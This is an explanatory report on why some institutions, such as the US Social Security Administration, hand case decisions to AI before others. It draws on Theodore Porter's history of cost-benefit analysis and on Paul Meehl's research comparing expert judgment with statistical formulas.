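# Which Institutions Hand Decisions to AI First, and Why

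## What does it mean for an institution to hand a decision to AI?

Public agencies, courts, insurers, hospitals and banks decide millions of individual cases, such as whether a person receives a disability pension, whether a builder gets a permit, or how risky a borrower or defendant is. For a long time, officials and professionals decided these cases themselves, sometimes with the help of forms, tables and formulas. AI systems can now score an application or read a whole file, and some institutions let the system decide the case. Others have access to the same technology but use it only for clerical help or not at all.

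A decision here means settling one case for one person or firm, as when an examiner finds that an applicant meets the legal definition of disability. The legislature that wrote the definition made a rule. Getting from the rule to the decision involves discretion, the freedom of an official or professional to decide a case by their own judgment. The idea owes much to Michael Lipsky, a political scientist who studied "street-level bureaucrats" such as social workers and police officers. Building on his work, *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) divides discretion into professional expertise, value judgments and heuristic decision-making (roughly, rules of thumb). A disability examiner needs all three. For example, the examiner has to know how back injuries progress and choose how much weight to give a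 claimant's own account of pain when the medical record is thin.

An institution delegates a decision to AI when it lets an AI system settle the case, either outright or in practice because the person who signs rarely changes the result. An institution can therefore have delegated a decision even if a person signs every letter.

An institution has weak legitimacy when outsiders do not accept its decisions on its word alone. Administrative law, which governs public agencies, has some standard ways to make decisions more acceptable, and *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) highlights giving reasons, following established procedures and allowing public participation. Inconsistent decisions can weaken legitimacy. Some judges who hear US disability appeals granted 10% of their cases and others 90%, a spread that raised doubts about fairness for many years, according to the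 National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* on AI and disability benefits (2025).

### Outside scrutiny and oversight

This report distinguishes outside scrutiny from oversight, though people use the terms interchangeably in everyday speech. Outside scrutiny means challenges to an institution's decisions by courts, legislators, rival agencies, the press or organised interests. Oversight means checks by people on an AI system's decisions, including review, audit, appeal and disclosure.

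The political scientist Mark Bovens offers a way to distinguish outside scrutiny from oversight. He describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, in which the actor owes the forum an explanation and may face consequences. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) takes up this account. Under outside scrutiny, the institution itself must answer to a forum outside it. In oversight, people check a machine's output, and they often work for the institution that bought the machine.

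A politician and a reporter have recently challenged the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which pays disability benefits to former service members, from outside. In July 2026 Nikki Budzinski, a member of Congress, said some VA employees were reporting incorrect information from claims-processing technology (Robles, 2026, *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). In November Hogan (2026), in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*, reported employees' accounts of an automated tool whose mistakes can delay or deny benefits. By contrast, an employee who notices that the tool has misread a date, and corrects it before the decision goes out, is exercising oversight.

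Some events count as both outside scrutiny of an institution and oversight of its AI system, such as a court ruling that overturns a denial the system produced. The distinction is still useful because outside scrutiny can come decades before any AI system and may be one of the reasons an institution buys one, while oversight of the system can only start once it is in place. An agency may also face constant attacks in the legislature while nobody reviews its software's decisions.

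### One disability claim, four degrees of delegation

The Social Security Administration (SSA) runs two US disability programmes, one for people with a work record and one for people in need. The National Academies' *Disability Adjudication Policy* (2026) describes how a claim proceeds. A local field office takes the application and checks the non-medical requirements. A state office, the Disability Determination Service, then gathers the medical evidence, makes the initial decision, and reviews that decision if the claimant asks for reconsideration. The claimant can then appeal to an administrative law judge.

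The National Academy of Social Insurance puts the volume of Social Security disability claims at about 2.2 million a year, and one person's medical records can exceed 1,000 pages, around 80% of them unstructured. About 1.2 million initial claims were waiting in July 2024, up from 523,000 in 2017. The Social Security Administration has since reported cutting the backlog by 30%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says*.

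Take an invented claimant, a warehouse worker with a spinal injury and depression, whose file runs to 1,000 pages.

At the first degree, AI summarises the file. The system sorts the pages and shows the examiner the passages on the spine and the depression, and the examiner decides. SSA already has a tool of this type, IMAGEN, which organises medical evidence for some state examiners. The examiner does lose a little discretion, because if the summary omits a psychiatrist's note on page 640, the examiner may never weigh it. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025) describes this as a general pattern, in which AI changes how an organisation arranges discretion more than whether discretion exists, and can move it to places that are harder to see.

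At the second degree, AI recommends. It adds a proposed answer to the summary, such as "deny: can do seated work", and the examiner accepts, amends or rejects it. SSA is moving some way in this direction. It plans to give examiners real-time feedback and decision support and to flag possible problems in their written reasons, according to *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*, published by TMF, a federal fund for modernising government technology. The fund says the motive is complex medical records, limited staff and a growing backlog.

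At the third degree, AI decides subject to human sign-off. The system produces the finished decision, including the letter to the worker, and the letter goes out once an examiner approves it. The examiner only has to agree, rather than put together a decision from a recommendation.

At the fourth degree, AI decides and people review only appeals. The worker receives a denial that nobody at the agency has read. The National Academy of Social Insurance notes that some benefit programmes have already removed human review in this way. Relying on appeals misses the errors that nobody contests. The Academy estimates that even when human examiners make the initial decisions, 48% of the initial denials that claimants appeal end in an award, and many other applicants who might have won drop out before then.

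The SSA tools described here belong to the first two degrees, and the Academy's task force wants people to remain the final decision makers. The third and fourth degrees are therefore hypothetical in the example of the worker's claim.

### When sign-off amounts to no review

Requiring a person to approve every result is clearly different on paper from using a system that nobody checks before an appeal, but a heavy workload can remove that difference in practice. In the invented example below, three offices use the same AI system, which gets 200 of every 1,000 claims wrong, and a reviewer's day lasts eight hours.

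| Invented figures | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal arrangement | Human sign-off | Human sign-off | Appeals only |
| Claims per reviewer per day | 6 | 60 | None before appeal |
| Minutes per claim | 80 | 8 | 0 |
| Results changed before appeal, per 1,000 | 150 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong results that take effect, per 1,000 | 50 | 195 | 200 |

Offices A and B have the same rule and would look identical on an organisation chart, but for the warehouse worker, Office B is almost the same as Office C.

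A little arithmetic shows what the share of changed results can and cannot reveal. Suppose reviewers never overturn a correct result. The share they change, *r*, is then the system's error rate, *e*, multiplied by the share of errors they catch, *c*:

*r = e × c*

In Office A that gives 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15, and in Office B 0.20 × 0.025 = 0.005. A system with an error rate of 0.5% and a reviewer who catches every mistake also gives 0.005. The AI system settles 199 claims in 200 in both this case and Office B, so both count as decision delegation. Only the oversight in the 0.5% case is effective, but *r* alone cannot show this difference. Workload offers some evidence, since a reviewer with eight minutes for a 1,000-page file would have to read about two pages a second. A better check is to slip files with known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewer corrects.

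US federal guidance draws a similar line. Since 2025 the government has labeled AI "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people, and agencies must meet minimum risk-management requirements when they use it. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) explains how agencies should apply the label when they recruit. Kupor, who heads the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human-resources agency, calls the test "functional, not formal". If officials in practice approve AI outputs without examining the underlying record themselves, the output remains a principal basis for the decision, even if a review step exists on paper. The same is true if the recorded reasons for a rejection merely restate the AI's. The label generally doesn't apply if an official examines the record and uses it to justify the result.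 The test's weak point is its reliance on documentation, since Office B could probably produce a tidy record of its eight-minute reviews.

An office can end up with Office B's arrangement without anyone choosing it. Adensamer and colleagues point out that staff remain responsible for their decisions after a tool arrives, while managers expect them to work faster. The National Academy of Social Insurance identifies another cause, automation bias, which is the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation uncritically. This habit may be barely noticeable at first, while staff are still testing the tool, and grow as they become less vigilant. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that case-by-case approval "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput". Only evidence from real offices, not invented numbers, can show how often this happens.

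### Formulas, learned scores and models that read

The worker's claim could pass through quite different machinery at any of these degrees.

A scoring formula is a fixed calculation that turns recorded facts about a case into a number used to decide it. A hypothetical formula might give three points to a claimant who cannot stand for an hour, two to one who cannot lift five kilograms, and two to one diagnosed with severe depression, with five points enough to qualify. Anyone who has the facts and the formula can redo the sum. The claimant can dispute a fact, argue that depression deserves more than two points, or ask the person who chose that number to explain it. Writers disagree about whether to call such a calculation AI, since only broader definitions include simple computer algorithms.

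A machine-learned score is also a number, but a computer works out the weights from past cases. The Social Security Administration (SSA) uses one in its Quick Disability Determinations process to screen new applications for claims that are very likely to succeed and have medical evidence readily available. SSA (2024) says that it bases the scores on forms from millions of earlier applicants and routinely refines the model. A high score moves a claim up the queue, which matters when waits run to many months. The National Academy of Social Insurance describes an outside study of the model that reached no firm verdict on bias but found that the fast-tracked cases were mostly cancers, and that Black and Hispanic claimants were among the underrepresented groups. Claimants have a harder time objecting to these weights than to a formula's, because no official picked them and the main defence of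 them is that they fit past results.

A language model can read the doctors' letters in a file directly, without a list of recorded facts, and write a summary, a recommendation or a full decision. This brings it closer to an examiner's work, which includes interpreting vague words. Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders Assessment*, using a question from Poland's disability boards. The boards must say whether a person needs constant or long-term help because of a limited capacity for independent living, which the regulations tie to meeting "basic life needs". Seven language models and 35 physicians and psychologists read fictional cases, rated how well each person functioned, and answered yes or no.

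The ratings of functioning had no statistically significant relation to the yes-or-no answers in either group. The models answered yes about as often as the physicians did and less often than the psychologists. Differing interpretations of "basic life needs" may explain this pattern. In their explanations, most of the models and physicians took the phrase to mean things like eating, washing and moving about, while most psychologists included emotional and social needs.

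The samples were small, and the researchers gave the models only the task, so an agency that supplied detailed instructions might well get different interpretations of "basic need." Still, the models applied an interpretation that no disability board had chosen, whereas anyone who writes a formula has to decide what counts as a basic need before the first claim arrives.

An agency can combine these systems, for instance by having a language model extract the facts and a formula add them up. It can also delegate as much or as little of the decision as it chooses to any of them, so a simple formula might issue final denials while a very capable language model only summarises. A product's name doesn't show which kind of system it is or how much it decides. The Social Security Administration's *Super intelligence at Social Security* page now applies the term "super intelligence" to the agency's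 AI and dates its use back more than 20 years, well before language models of this kind existed.

### Who delegates early?

The question is what predicts early delegation among institutions with access to the same AI. An institution delegates early if it reaches the appeals-only arrangement, or a form of sign-off in which reviewers rarely change anything, before comparable institutions do. The comparison has to cover one kind of decision at a time. SSA, for example, could let a model sort new claims for decades and still keep judges in charge of its hearings.

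A better model becomes available to every institution that can buy it at about the same time. General capability may therefore explain why delegation grows overall, but not why one buyer delegates decisions years before another. US officials have complained about slow adopters for some time. In a statement published by the White House (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed a widening gap in federal AI adoption on bureaucracy and outdated procurement. Sixteen months later, Kupor was still warning agencies that they might be losing efficiency and quality by not using AI in hiring.

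How well AI performs a task is a separate question from whether an institution lets it decide. The National Academy of Social Insurance reports that developers have produced fewer AI tools for mental health, where disability decisions are more complex, so a human examiner might continue to judge the warehouse worker's depression for longer than the spinal injury. But even when two agencies use the same model to judge the same condition, one can hand it the decision while the other leaves the decision to an examiner.

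One explanation is that institutions with weak legitimacy hand decisions to AI first, because officials whom outsiders do not trust have the most to gain from a procedure that appears to exclude their personal judgment. This explanation applies to AI the historian Theodore Porter's argument about the spread of numbers in public life.

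## Why did officials replace expert judgment with numbers before computers?

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), Theodore Porter argues that insurance actuaries, accountants and the engineers who planned dams and canals adopted strict methods of calculation because powerful outsiders did not trust their judgment. Many of them would rather have used that judgment. The standard explanation for the spread of calculation through government and business had been that administrators copied scientists because numbers had worked in physics and chemistry. Berman and Hirschman (2018), in *The sociology of quantification*, write that scholars in their field universally refer to Porter's book, and that this is probably the closest the field comes to a common theoretical language.

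### The argument, step by step

1. An official who makes a public decision needs other people to accept it, including some who lose by it.
2. If those people trust the official, or the official's profession, the official's word is enough.
3. Some officials and professions lack that trust, and rivals, courts, legislators or the public can dismiss their judgment as bias or favouritism.
4. A decision that follows from an explicit rule looks impersonal, because anyone who applied the rule would get the same answer.
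5. Officials who lack trust therefore give up discretion and follow rules, even if they believe their own judgment would give better decisions.

Porter uses the term "mechanical objectivity" for deciding by explicit rules or calculations that leave little room for personal judgment. Such rules are objective in the sense of being impersonal, but they can still be wrong every time.

Income tax illustrates why people might prefer a rule to a better judge. Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, imagines two alternatives to a detailed tax code. Citizens could pay whatever they thought was fair, but most would find reasons to pay less. Or experts, whom he calls "accountant-kings", could tell each person what to pay. Porter grants that they might do better than the rules, but their assessments would vary from place to place, and taxpayers would soon suspect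 the experts of abusing their power.

People who don't face this suspicion can manage without rules. Porter suggests defining an elite as the people "entitled to exercise discretion over matters of public interest". In much of Europe this entitlement came with birth and upbringing. The French social researcher Frédéric Le Play wrote in 1885 that a state with a hereditary aristocracy did not really need statistics, because its rulers had learned to govern from childhood. By then, people with no practical experience of public affairs could reach high office, and Le Play thought statistics might partly make up for their inexperience.

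The argument also implies that the least respected scientific fields should have the strictest rules. Porter reports that formal statistical tests entered psychology mainly through educational testing and parapsychology, the study of claims such as telepathy. Parapsychologists needed any evidence of objectivity they could get. High-energy physicists use far more mathematics, but *In Numbers We Trust*, Ravetz's (1997) review of Porter's book, notes that the leading physicists rely heavily on personal assessments of one another. They can do this because they belong to a small community whose members know whom to believe.

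The fourth step works only if outsiders can see the rule, or at least believe that it leaves the official no choice. The rules in Porter's cases usually met this condition, but an AI model may not. Even when people could see the rule, the history of American dams shows that reading it closely often gave them more to argue about.

### How the Army engineers lost their discretion

The US Army Corps of Engineers plans and builds river channels, harbours and flood defences. Early in the twentieth century, other officials usually accepted its economic figures on its authority alone, according to Porter's chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*. The Corps therefore had little need to standardise its methods.

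"Trust" may be too generous a word here. Porter describes a patronage system in which the members of the congressional committees that oversaw the Corps were eager to win projects for their own districts and did not look very hard at calculations that favoured those projects. An agency can evidently keep its discretion for years because its overseers like the results, whatever they think of its expertise.

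The Corps first came under pressure to standardise its methods as its work grew. Flood-control laws in 1917 and 1928 enlarged its budget, and in 1927 Congress told it to study every major river basin. The National Research Council's *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004) reports that the Corps's routine economic procedures were standardised in the 1920s and links this to the growing budgets. This complicates a simple version of Porter's argument, because the Corps had begun to standardise well before the worst attacks on it.

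Congress then passed the Flood Control Act of 1936, which allowed the federal government to take part in a flood-control project if the benefits, whoever received them, exceeded the estimated costs. The act also required that people's lives and social security would otherwise suffer, which a ratio could not measure. In practice, the Army Corps of Engineers had to find a benefit-cost ratio above one before Congress could authorise a project. The idea that public works should be worth their cost was centuries old, and the act did not immediately change the Corps's methods. But it came with a huge increase in spending on water projects, which attracted stronger opponents, and it allowed them to challenge a project by disputing its ratio.

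Electric utilities were among those opponents, because they regarded power from public dams as government interference in private business. They told Congress that the Corps had exaggerated the value of the electricity by ignoring how demand varies over the day. Power generated at three in the morning is worth less than power generated at dinner time. Railway companies made similar complaints about canals, which would compete with them for freight. At hearings that had once been friendly, their representatives made the engineers explain how they had sampled shippers, predicted traffic, estimated the savings over other transport and chosen an interest rate.

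The companies rarely stopped a project, but Porter argues that their questions made it very hard for the Corps to defend its discretion. An engineer who had relied on experience to estimate the freight on a canal now had to describe a method, and once the method was on the record, opponents could compare it with the one used for the next canal.

### The Kings River dispute

Other government agencies caused the Corps even more trouble. The Bureau of Reclamation, part of the Department of the Interior, built irrigation dams in the dry western states, while the Department of Agriculture controlled run-off to help small farmers and prevent soil erosion. Each agency officially had its own task, but one dam can serve several purposes.

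Both the Corps and the Bureau wanted to build a dam at Pine Flat, on the Kings River in California. The dam would hold back floodwater and release it when farmers needed it. Roosevelt's government directed that the balance of benefits between irrigation and flood control would determine which agency got the project. The agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory answers.

The Bureau of Reclamation's *Kings River project in California* (1940) is dated 23 January, and the Corps's rival report, which Congress printed as *Kings River and Tulare Lake, Calif* (1940), has a covering letter dated 29 January. By June a local irrigation company had commissioned a private study of both, Benedict and Lippincott's *Review of the reports on the Kings River multiple purpose project* (1940). In Porter's account, the planning process was by then completely out of control.

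How the agencies classified the benefits mattered to local landowners. If a dam was built for irrigation under reclamation law, an owner could use its water on no more than 160 acres, unless the owner met certain legal conditions. The Corps's reports proposed no such limit. The choice of agency could therefore determine whether large farms got the water, and Ravetz describes small and large farmers manipulating the two analyses for their own purposes.

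Roosevelt supported the Bureau and Congress supported the Corps. Congress authorised the project in the Flood Control Act of 1944, at an estimated cost of $19.7 million, and gave the construction to the Corps. The government was still in court over the 160-acre limit in 1972. In *United States v. Tulare Lake Canal Company*, federal district judge Crocker (1972) listed Congress's reasons for choosing flood control, beginning with studies that showed larger benefits from flood control than from irrigation. He also observed that Congress, the president and the agencies had said so much that every side could find a quotation to support it. The calculation gave Congress a reason it could state in public, but the agencies still disagreed, and Congress and the president each backed the agency whose answer they preferred.

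The agencies fought openly over the river for more than a decade. They first tried to negotiate common methods. When this failed, they had to justify their makeshift techniques by economic principles independent of both agencies. The Bureau of the Budget, which answered to the president, supervised the process and issued guidance in 1952, while a committee of the river agencies produced a manual called the Green Book. The agencies also began to hire academic economists to apply the methods.

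Porter (2007), in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem*, points out that engineers practised cost-benefit analysis before economists became involved. This order of events is some of his best evidence. If officials had adopted the method because economists had discovered a better way to choose dams, the economists should have come first. The engineers needed a defence, and they recruited economists when their own version failed.

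### How assumptions move a ratio past one

A small example shows why a rule as simple as "benefits must exceed costs" settled so little. Suppose an invented dam costs $20 million and lasts 50 years. Every year it prevents $800,000 of flood damage and supplies irrigation water worth $200,000. A dollar of benefit in the distant future is worth less than a dollar today, so the engineer discounts future benefits at an interest rate. If *B* is the annual benefit, *C* the building cost, *r* the interest rate and *n* the number of years, and the dam needs no maintenance, then:

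*ratio = (B ÷ C) × [1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ] ÷ r*

At 4%, 50 years of benefits are worth about $21.5 million today, and the dam passes with a ratio of 1.07.

| Invented dam, 50-year life | Annual benefits | Interest rate | Benefits in today's value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | $1,000,000 | 4% | $21.5m | 1.07 |
| Irrigation left out | $800,000 | 4% | $17.2m | 0.86 |
| Higher interest rate | $1,000,000 | 5% | $18.3m | 0.91 |
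| Higher rate, plus 30,000 visits a year at $2.90 | $1,087,000 | 5% | $19.8m | 0.99 |
| Higher rate, plus 30,000 visits a year at $8.69 | $1,260,700 | 5% | $23.0m | 1.15 |

Every row describes the same dam. A critic can make it look unjustified by arguing for an interest rate above roughly 4.4%, and a supporter can justify it again by counting the people who will come to fish and swim.

The two prices for a visit are real. According to the National Research Council, Corps guidance from 2002 valued a day of general recreation at between $2.90 and $8.69, and analysts chose a figure in this range by awarding points for the quality of the experience. In the invented case, the number of points could determine whether the dam gets built. The engineer still exercises discretion, but now does so by filling in a scoresheet that few members of Congress would read.

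The Corps still asks Congress to authorise a project if its analysis shows national economic benefits greater than the costs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Benefit-Cost Analysis and the Discount Rate* (2003). Economists do not generally recommend using the analysis this way. The National Research Council cites a 1996 essay in which 11 prominent economists advised against binding agencies to strict benefit-cost tests. Estimates can be very uncertain, money may not measure everything that matters, and a total doesn't show who gains and who loses. The Council concluded that the strict rule in the 1936 act was inconsistent with best practice in modern economics. This fits Porter's argument well, because a strict cut-off is a crude way to find the best project but makes more sense as a restraint on people suspected of favouritism, including members of Congress.

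### Accountants, actuaries and French engineers

American accountants had a similar experience to the Corps. An experienced accountant can often tell when a company's accounts are legal but misleading. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading accountants argued that figures alone never gave investors enough information, that accountancy was an art of interpretation, and that the public would do better to rely on professional judgment. But government regulators wanted standard categories because they feared investors would otherwise lose confidence in company accounts.

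The accountants largely lost, and they set up their own standards board so that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, would not dictate everything to them. Some were unhappy with the standards. Surfing Complexity's *Book review* (2024) quotes the accountant Walter Wilcox, who complained in 1941 that cost was "a very elusive concept" and that cost figures gave a false impression of accuracy.

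The accountants' own board matters for the fifth step of Porter's argument because it makes it harder to tell whether a rule was chosen or imposed. Porter writes that giving up judgment in this way is rarely voluntary. A profession may write its own rules only because a regulator would otherwise write worse ones.

British actuaries did better at defending expert judgment in the nineteenth century. After some insurance companies collected premiums for years and then collapsed, leaving customers with nothing, a parliamentary committee asked how the government could tell a sound company from an unsound one. Experienced actuaries from reputable firms replied that no formula could do it, and warned that uniform rules of calculation might produce "uniform errors". Charles Ansell, who had testified to another committee a decade earlier, feared that the post of government actuary would go to a brilliant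 young mathematician straight from university who knew nothing about the business.

According to Ravetz, the actuaries also argued that too much openness could alarm the public unnecessarily, and proposed that regulators and companies deal with problems through private understandings. They kept their discretion despite scandals serious enough to appear in Dickens's fiction.

In a 1999 review of Porter's book, Hagendijk asks why the American accountants failed where the British actuaries had succeeded. Porter answers that the actuaries had enough standing to make Parliament accept their word. He gives a related answer for the French state engineers of the Corps des Ponts et Chaussées, who planned roads, bridges and railways, and who also resisted pressure to turn their judgments into rules that anyone could apply. In Hagendijk's summary, they could resist because they were organised as a professional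 elite, firmly integrated into the centralised French state.

The French engineers had an excellent mathematical education, so an inability to do the sums cannot explain why they relied on judgment. *Why We Trust Numbers More Than People* (Livingstone, 1997), a review of the book, notes that they debated how to price public works and estimate road traffic. They calculated a great deal, but they did not have to let the results determine their decisions.

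The comparison between the American and French engineers is probably the most useful in the book, since both groups worked for the state and planned similar projects. But it doesn't establish what protected the French engineers' discretion. It may have been their prestige, or a political system that gave railway companies and rival departments fewer chances to cross-examine them. The American Corps also had considerable prestige, but it lost much of its discretion once hostile witnesses and other agencies could challenge its figures in Congress. This suggests that outside scrutiny may predict the move to rules better than low standing does. An institution that the public distrusts may keep its discretion if nobody has the power or the motive to contest its decisions.

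The other comparisons are looser. The British actuaries and the American accountants lived in different centuries and countries, and the Americans faced a far more powerful regulator. With so few cases and so many differences between them, the history can make Porter's explanation plausible but cannot show how much of the outcome was due to trust alone.

### The judgment that rules conceal

All of these groups kept using judgment after they adopted rules. Porter says that the accountants' "gray suits" conceal many acts of judgment behind what looks like routine computation, and that following a rule is always a matter of degree. Someone still has to decide whether a repair is an expense or an investment, or whether a new canal will take freight from the railway.

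Rules affect whether experts can admit to using their own judgment. In conversations with Adam Florin for the magazine *Triple Canopy* that began in 2017, Porter said that the authority to deviate from rules was a form of power, and that accountants and public engineers often lacked the credibility to do so (Florin and Porter). A doctor could say that a patient was an exception, but an Army engineer who said the same about a dam would have been suspected of acting at the request of a member of Congress.

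Experts can gain influence by appearing to set aside their own judgment. Critics often accuse economists of using cost-benefit analysis to take over political decisions. Porter partly agrees, but he thinks others let economists take part in those decisions because they appear to apply rules rather than express their own views. He calls this "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence", and notes that showing an economist to have acted arbitrarily, or even creatively, is a damning criticism.

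Porter later put more weight on the discretion that officials keep under rules. In *Revenge of the Humdrum* (2020), he calls the bureaucrat enslaved by rules an idealisation or even a myth. Bureaucracies impose order more strictly on the people they administer than on the administrators, who usually keep some discretion. He adds that the great expansion of printed statistics in the nineteenth century did more to provide a basis for expertise than to suppress it.

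This complicates the fifth step, because officials under attack may give up the appearance of discretion while keeping much of the substance. A rule-bound agency's records may then show no judgment at all, even though officials still exercise it. The opposite happens in the disability office where a human signs everything and reviews nothing, so that human judgment exists mainly on paper. In both cases, an outsider who reads only the official procedure will misjudge who or what is making the decision.

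### Objections and replies

Porter may have chosen cases that fit his argument. Surfing Complexity, whose writer largely agrees with him, observes that most of the book's case studies come from fields that faced explicit political pressure and were too weak to resist. Such cases don't show how often weak groups keep their discretion, or how often secure ones give it up. The book does include groups that resisted pressure, such as the actuaries and the French engineers, but it has no list of institutions under pressure that was compiled without regard to how they responded.

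The argument can also become circular. If the accountants' loss of discretion is the evidence that their profession was weak, then weakness cannot explain the loss. Porter comes close to this when he writes that accountants' deference to routines "displays their lack of elite status". To avoid this, a researcher has to measure exposure before the loss occurs, for example by counting hostile hearings, lawsuits and rival agencies with overlapping duties. The Corps case meets this test reasonably well, because the utilities, the railways and the Bureau attacked its figures before the agencies agreed on uniform methods. The standardisation of the 1920s meets it less well, and a larger budget may explain it better than distrust does.

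A more basic objection to Porter is that powerful institutions quantify too. Banks, large corporations and strong states all produce a great many figures, and the French engineers were as numerate as anyone. Porter replies that "where there is money there are bound to be numbers". He uses distrust to explain why regulators did not let accountants interpret their figures, not why accountants use figures at all. The same distinction applies to the French engineers, who used calculations to inform their judgment, whereas a ratio below one could stop an American flood-control project before Congress voted on it.

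This reply narrows and improves the argument. How much an institution calculates is poor evidence either way. The relevant fact is whether an official can disagree with the result and decide differently without getting into trouble.

People who deal with each other over long distances can need standard measures even when they trust each other. In eighteenth-century Europe, as Livingstone recounts, towns and regions measured grain by their own local weights, which were no use for trade further afield. A merchant buying grain from 300 kilometres away would need a common measure even if every seller were honest. Porter accepts this, and calls quantification a "technology of distance" for the same reason. He also thinks distance and distrust tend to go together, because people who never meet have little chance to learn whom to believe. But they are different causes, since an agency that adopts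 a uniform method so that 50 field offices can compare their results may have no critics.

It is also doubtful that numbers win officials the acceptance they want. Ravetz notes that when the railways opposed a waterway, the argument tended to shift from the calculations to the quality of the experts who presented them, so the engineers still had to rely on their standing as experts. He also warns that a calculation becomes meaningless when its users hide the uncertainty in its inputs. In environmental risk assessment, by contrast, practitioners openly admit that values and assumptions affect their figures, and he thinks this makes the field stronger. If he is right, the fourth step is too simple, because people sometimes give more credit to an expert who admits to using judgment.

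More recent flood-control planning gives him some support. According to a Cato Institute account of the Chehalis Basin in Washington state, benefit-cost analysis failed to relieve a long political conflict and even contributed to it. The account presents this case as typical.

Porter can answer that he was explaining why officials adopt calculation, and that they can adopt a defence that works badly. In his own example of the Kings River, numbers made a quarrel worse, and the agencies responded with more elaborate numbers. In an oral-history interview published by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, someone who had worked with both the Corps and the Bureau was unsure whether the more sophisticated methods gave better answers, "but at least it looks better". An agency that has to face a hostile committee may adopt such methods for that reason alone.

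Another, more favourable reading of this history is that rules spread because they treat people more fairly, and Porter has a good deal of sympathy for it. In the *Triple Canopy* interview he considers a welfare system in which a few officials hand out benefits according to their own sense of who is in need. He says they might well favour people close to them, and that the system would be especially bad for anyone who seemed different, even if no official meant any harm. Such claimants could want a strict rule for their own protection, whether or not the officials needed one for theirs. Porter would still let professionals use some discretion in applying the rules, since most people have been refused something reasonable because whoever wrote the rule had not foreseen their situation.

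## Where did scoring formulas take over, and where did professionals keep their judgment?

Nobody could settle whether the Army engineers' ratios were right, because people disagreed about what a dam was worth. Predictions about individuals are easier to check. A released prisoner either gets into serious trouble again within two years or doesn't, so researchers can compare an expert's forecast with a formula's. They began making these comparisons in the 1920s, and the formulas usually did at least as well as the experts. Most experts kept using their own judgment anyway. Some institutions switched to formulas, in one case 45 years after the evidence first appeared, so accuracy alone can't explain who switched or when.

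### Experts against formulas

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with a formula's. In clinical prediction, a person considers the facts of a case and forms an impression. In statistical or mechanical prediction, a fixed procedure, such as an equation, a table or a simple tally, combines the facts. People may still collect those facts, and an equation can include an interviewer's rating. Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the formula equalled or beat the experts in every study Meehl reviewed, once they corrected the scoring of one study.

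In a 1943 study, Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of students' grades with those of an equation that used only aptitude-test scores and high-school records. The counsellors also had personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about each student's life, and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, but men's grades significantly worse.

William Grove and four colleagues later gathered 136 studies with 617 comparisons, on subjects including medical diagnosis, business failure and parole violation. They left out any study in which the formula had information that the experts lacked, and in most of the rest, the experts had more information than the formula. Grove and Meehl treated a gap between the formula and the experts as decisive if it was at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% accuracy.

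By this standard, the formula won 64 studies (47%), the experts won 8 (6%), and 64 were roughly ties. The eight studies that the experts won had nothing obvious in common, and training and experience made little difference to how the experts compared with the formula. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full analysis published by Grove, Zald and colleagues in 2000, put the average advantage of mechanical methods at about 10%. The share of studies that formulas clearly won ranged from 33% to 47%, depending on the method of analysis.

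These results are strong but less decisive than people sometimes suggest. Grove and Meehl count a tie in the formula's favour because a formula generally costs less. A clinician could fairly answer that experts did about as well or better in 72 of the 136 studies, and that a tie is a poor reason to reorganise a profession. But when the two tie, a hospital or parole board also has no reason to prefer the expert on grounds of accuracy.

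Meehl's book made clinicians very anxious and prompted many new studies, some by researchers who hoped to contradict it. Clinicians objected that every patient is unique, that using statistics treats people as objects, and that sensible practitioners use both methods anyway. Grove and Meehl reply that practitioners can't follow both methods when the two disagree about whether to release a prisoner.

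Clinicians had a better objection, which was that they notice rare and decisive facts that no formula includes. It came from an example of Meehl's own, in which an equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday. Anyone who then learned that the professor had just broken a leg and was in a hip cast would ignore the equation.

Simple arithmetic limits how far this argument can go. Suppose an expert and a formula both make yes-or-no predictions, and the expert departs from the formula in a share *d* of cases. If the expert is right in a share *h* of those departures, the formula is right in the rest, so:

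*expert's accuracy − formula's accuracy = d × (2h − 1)*

An expert who departs from the formula in 20% of cases and is right in 40% of those ends up four percentage points less accurate than the formula. Departures help only if more than half of them are right, and if they usually were, experts would have beaten formulas in far more than eight studies. Grove and Meehl concede that some departures may still be worth making. Experts also disagree with formulas because they weigh the same facts inconsistently, and these errors could hide a smaller number of cases where the expert correctly relies on a fact the formula leaves out. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two.

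Inconsistency seems to be a large part of the trouble. In 1970 Goldberg fitted a separate equation to each of 29 clinicians' ratings of personality-test profiles. Although the equations only imitated the clinicians, they identified patients' diagnoses more accurately than the clinicians did, because an equation applies the same weights every time.

Grove and Meehl offer six explanations for why practitioners kept resisting formulas: fear for their jobs, professional pride, attachment to theories, the belief that formulas dehumanise patients, a general dislike of computers that outdo people, and, most important in their view, poor scientific education. All six concern what practitioners know and feel, but the list leaves out whether anyone could make them change.

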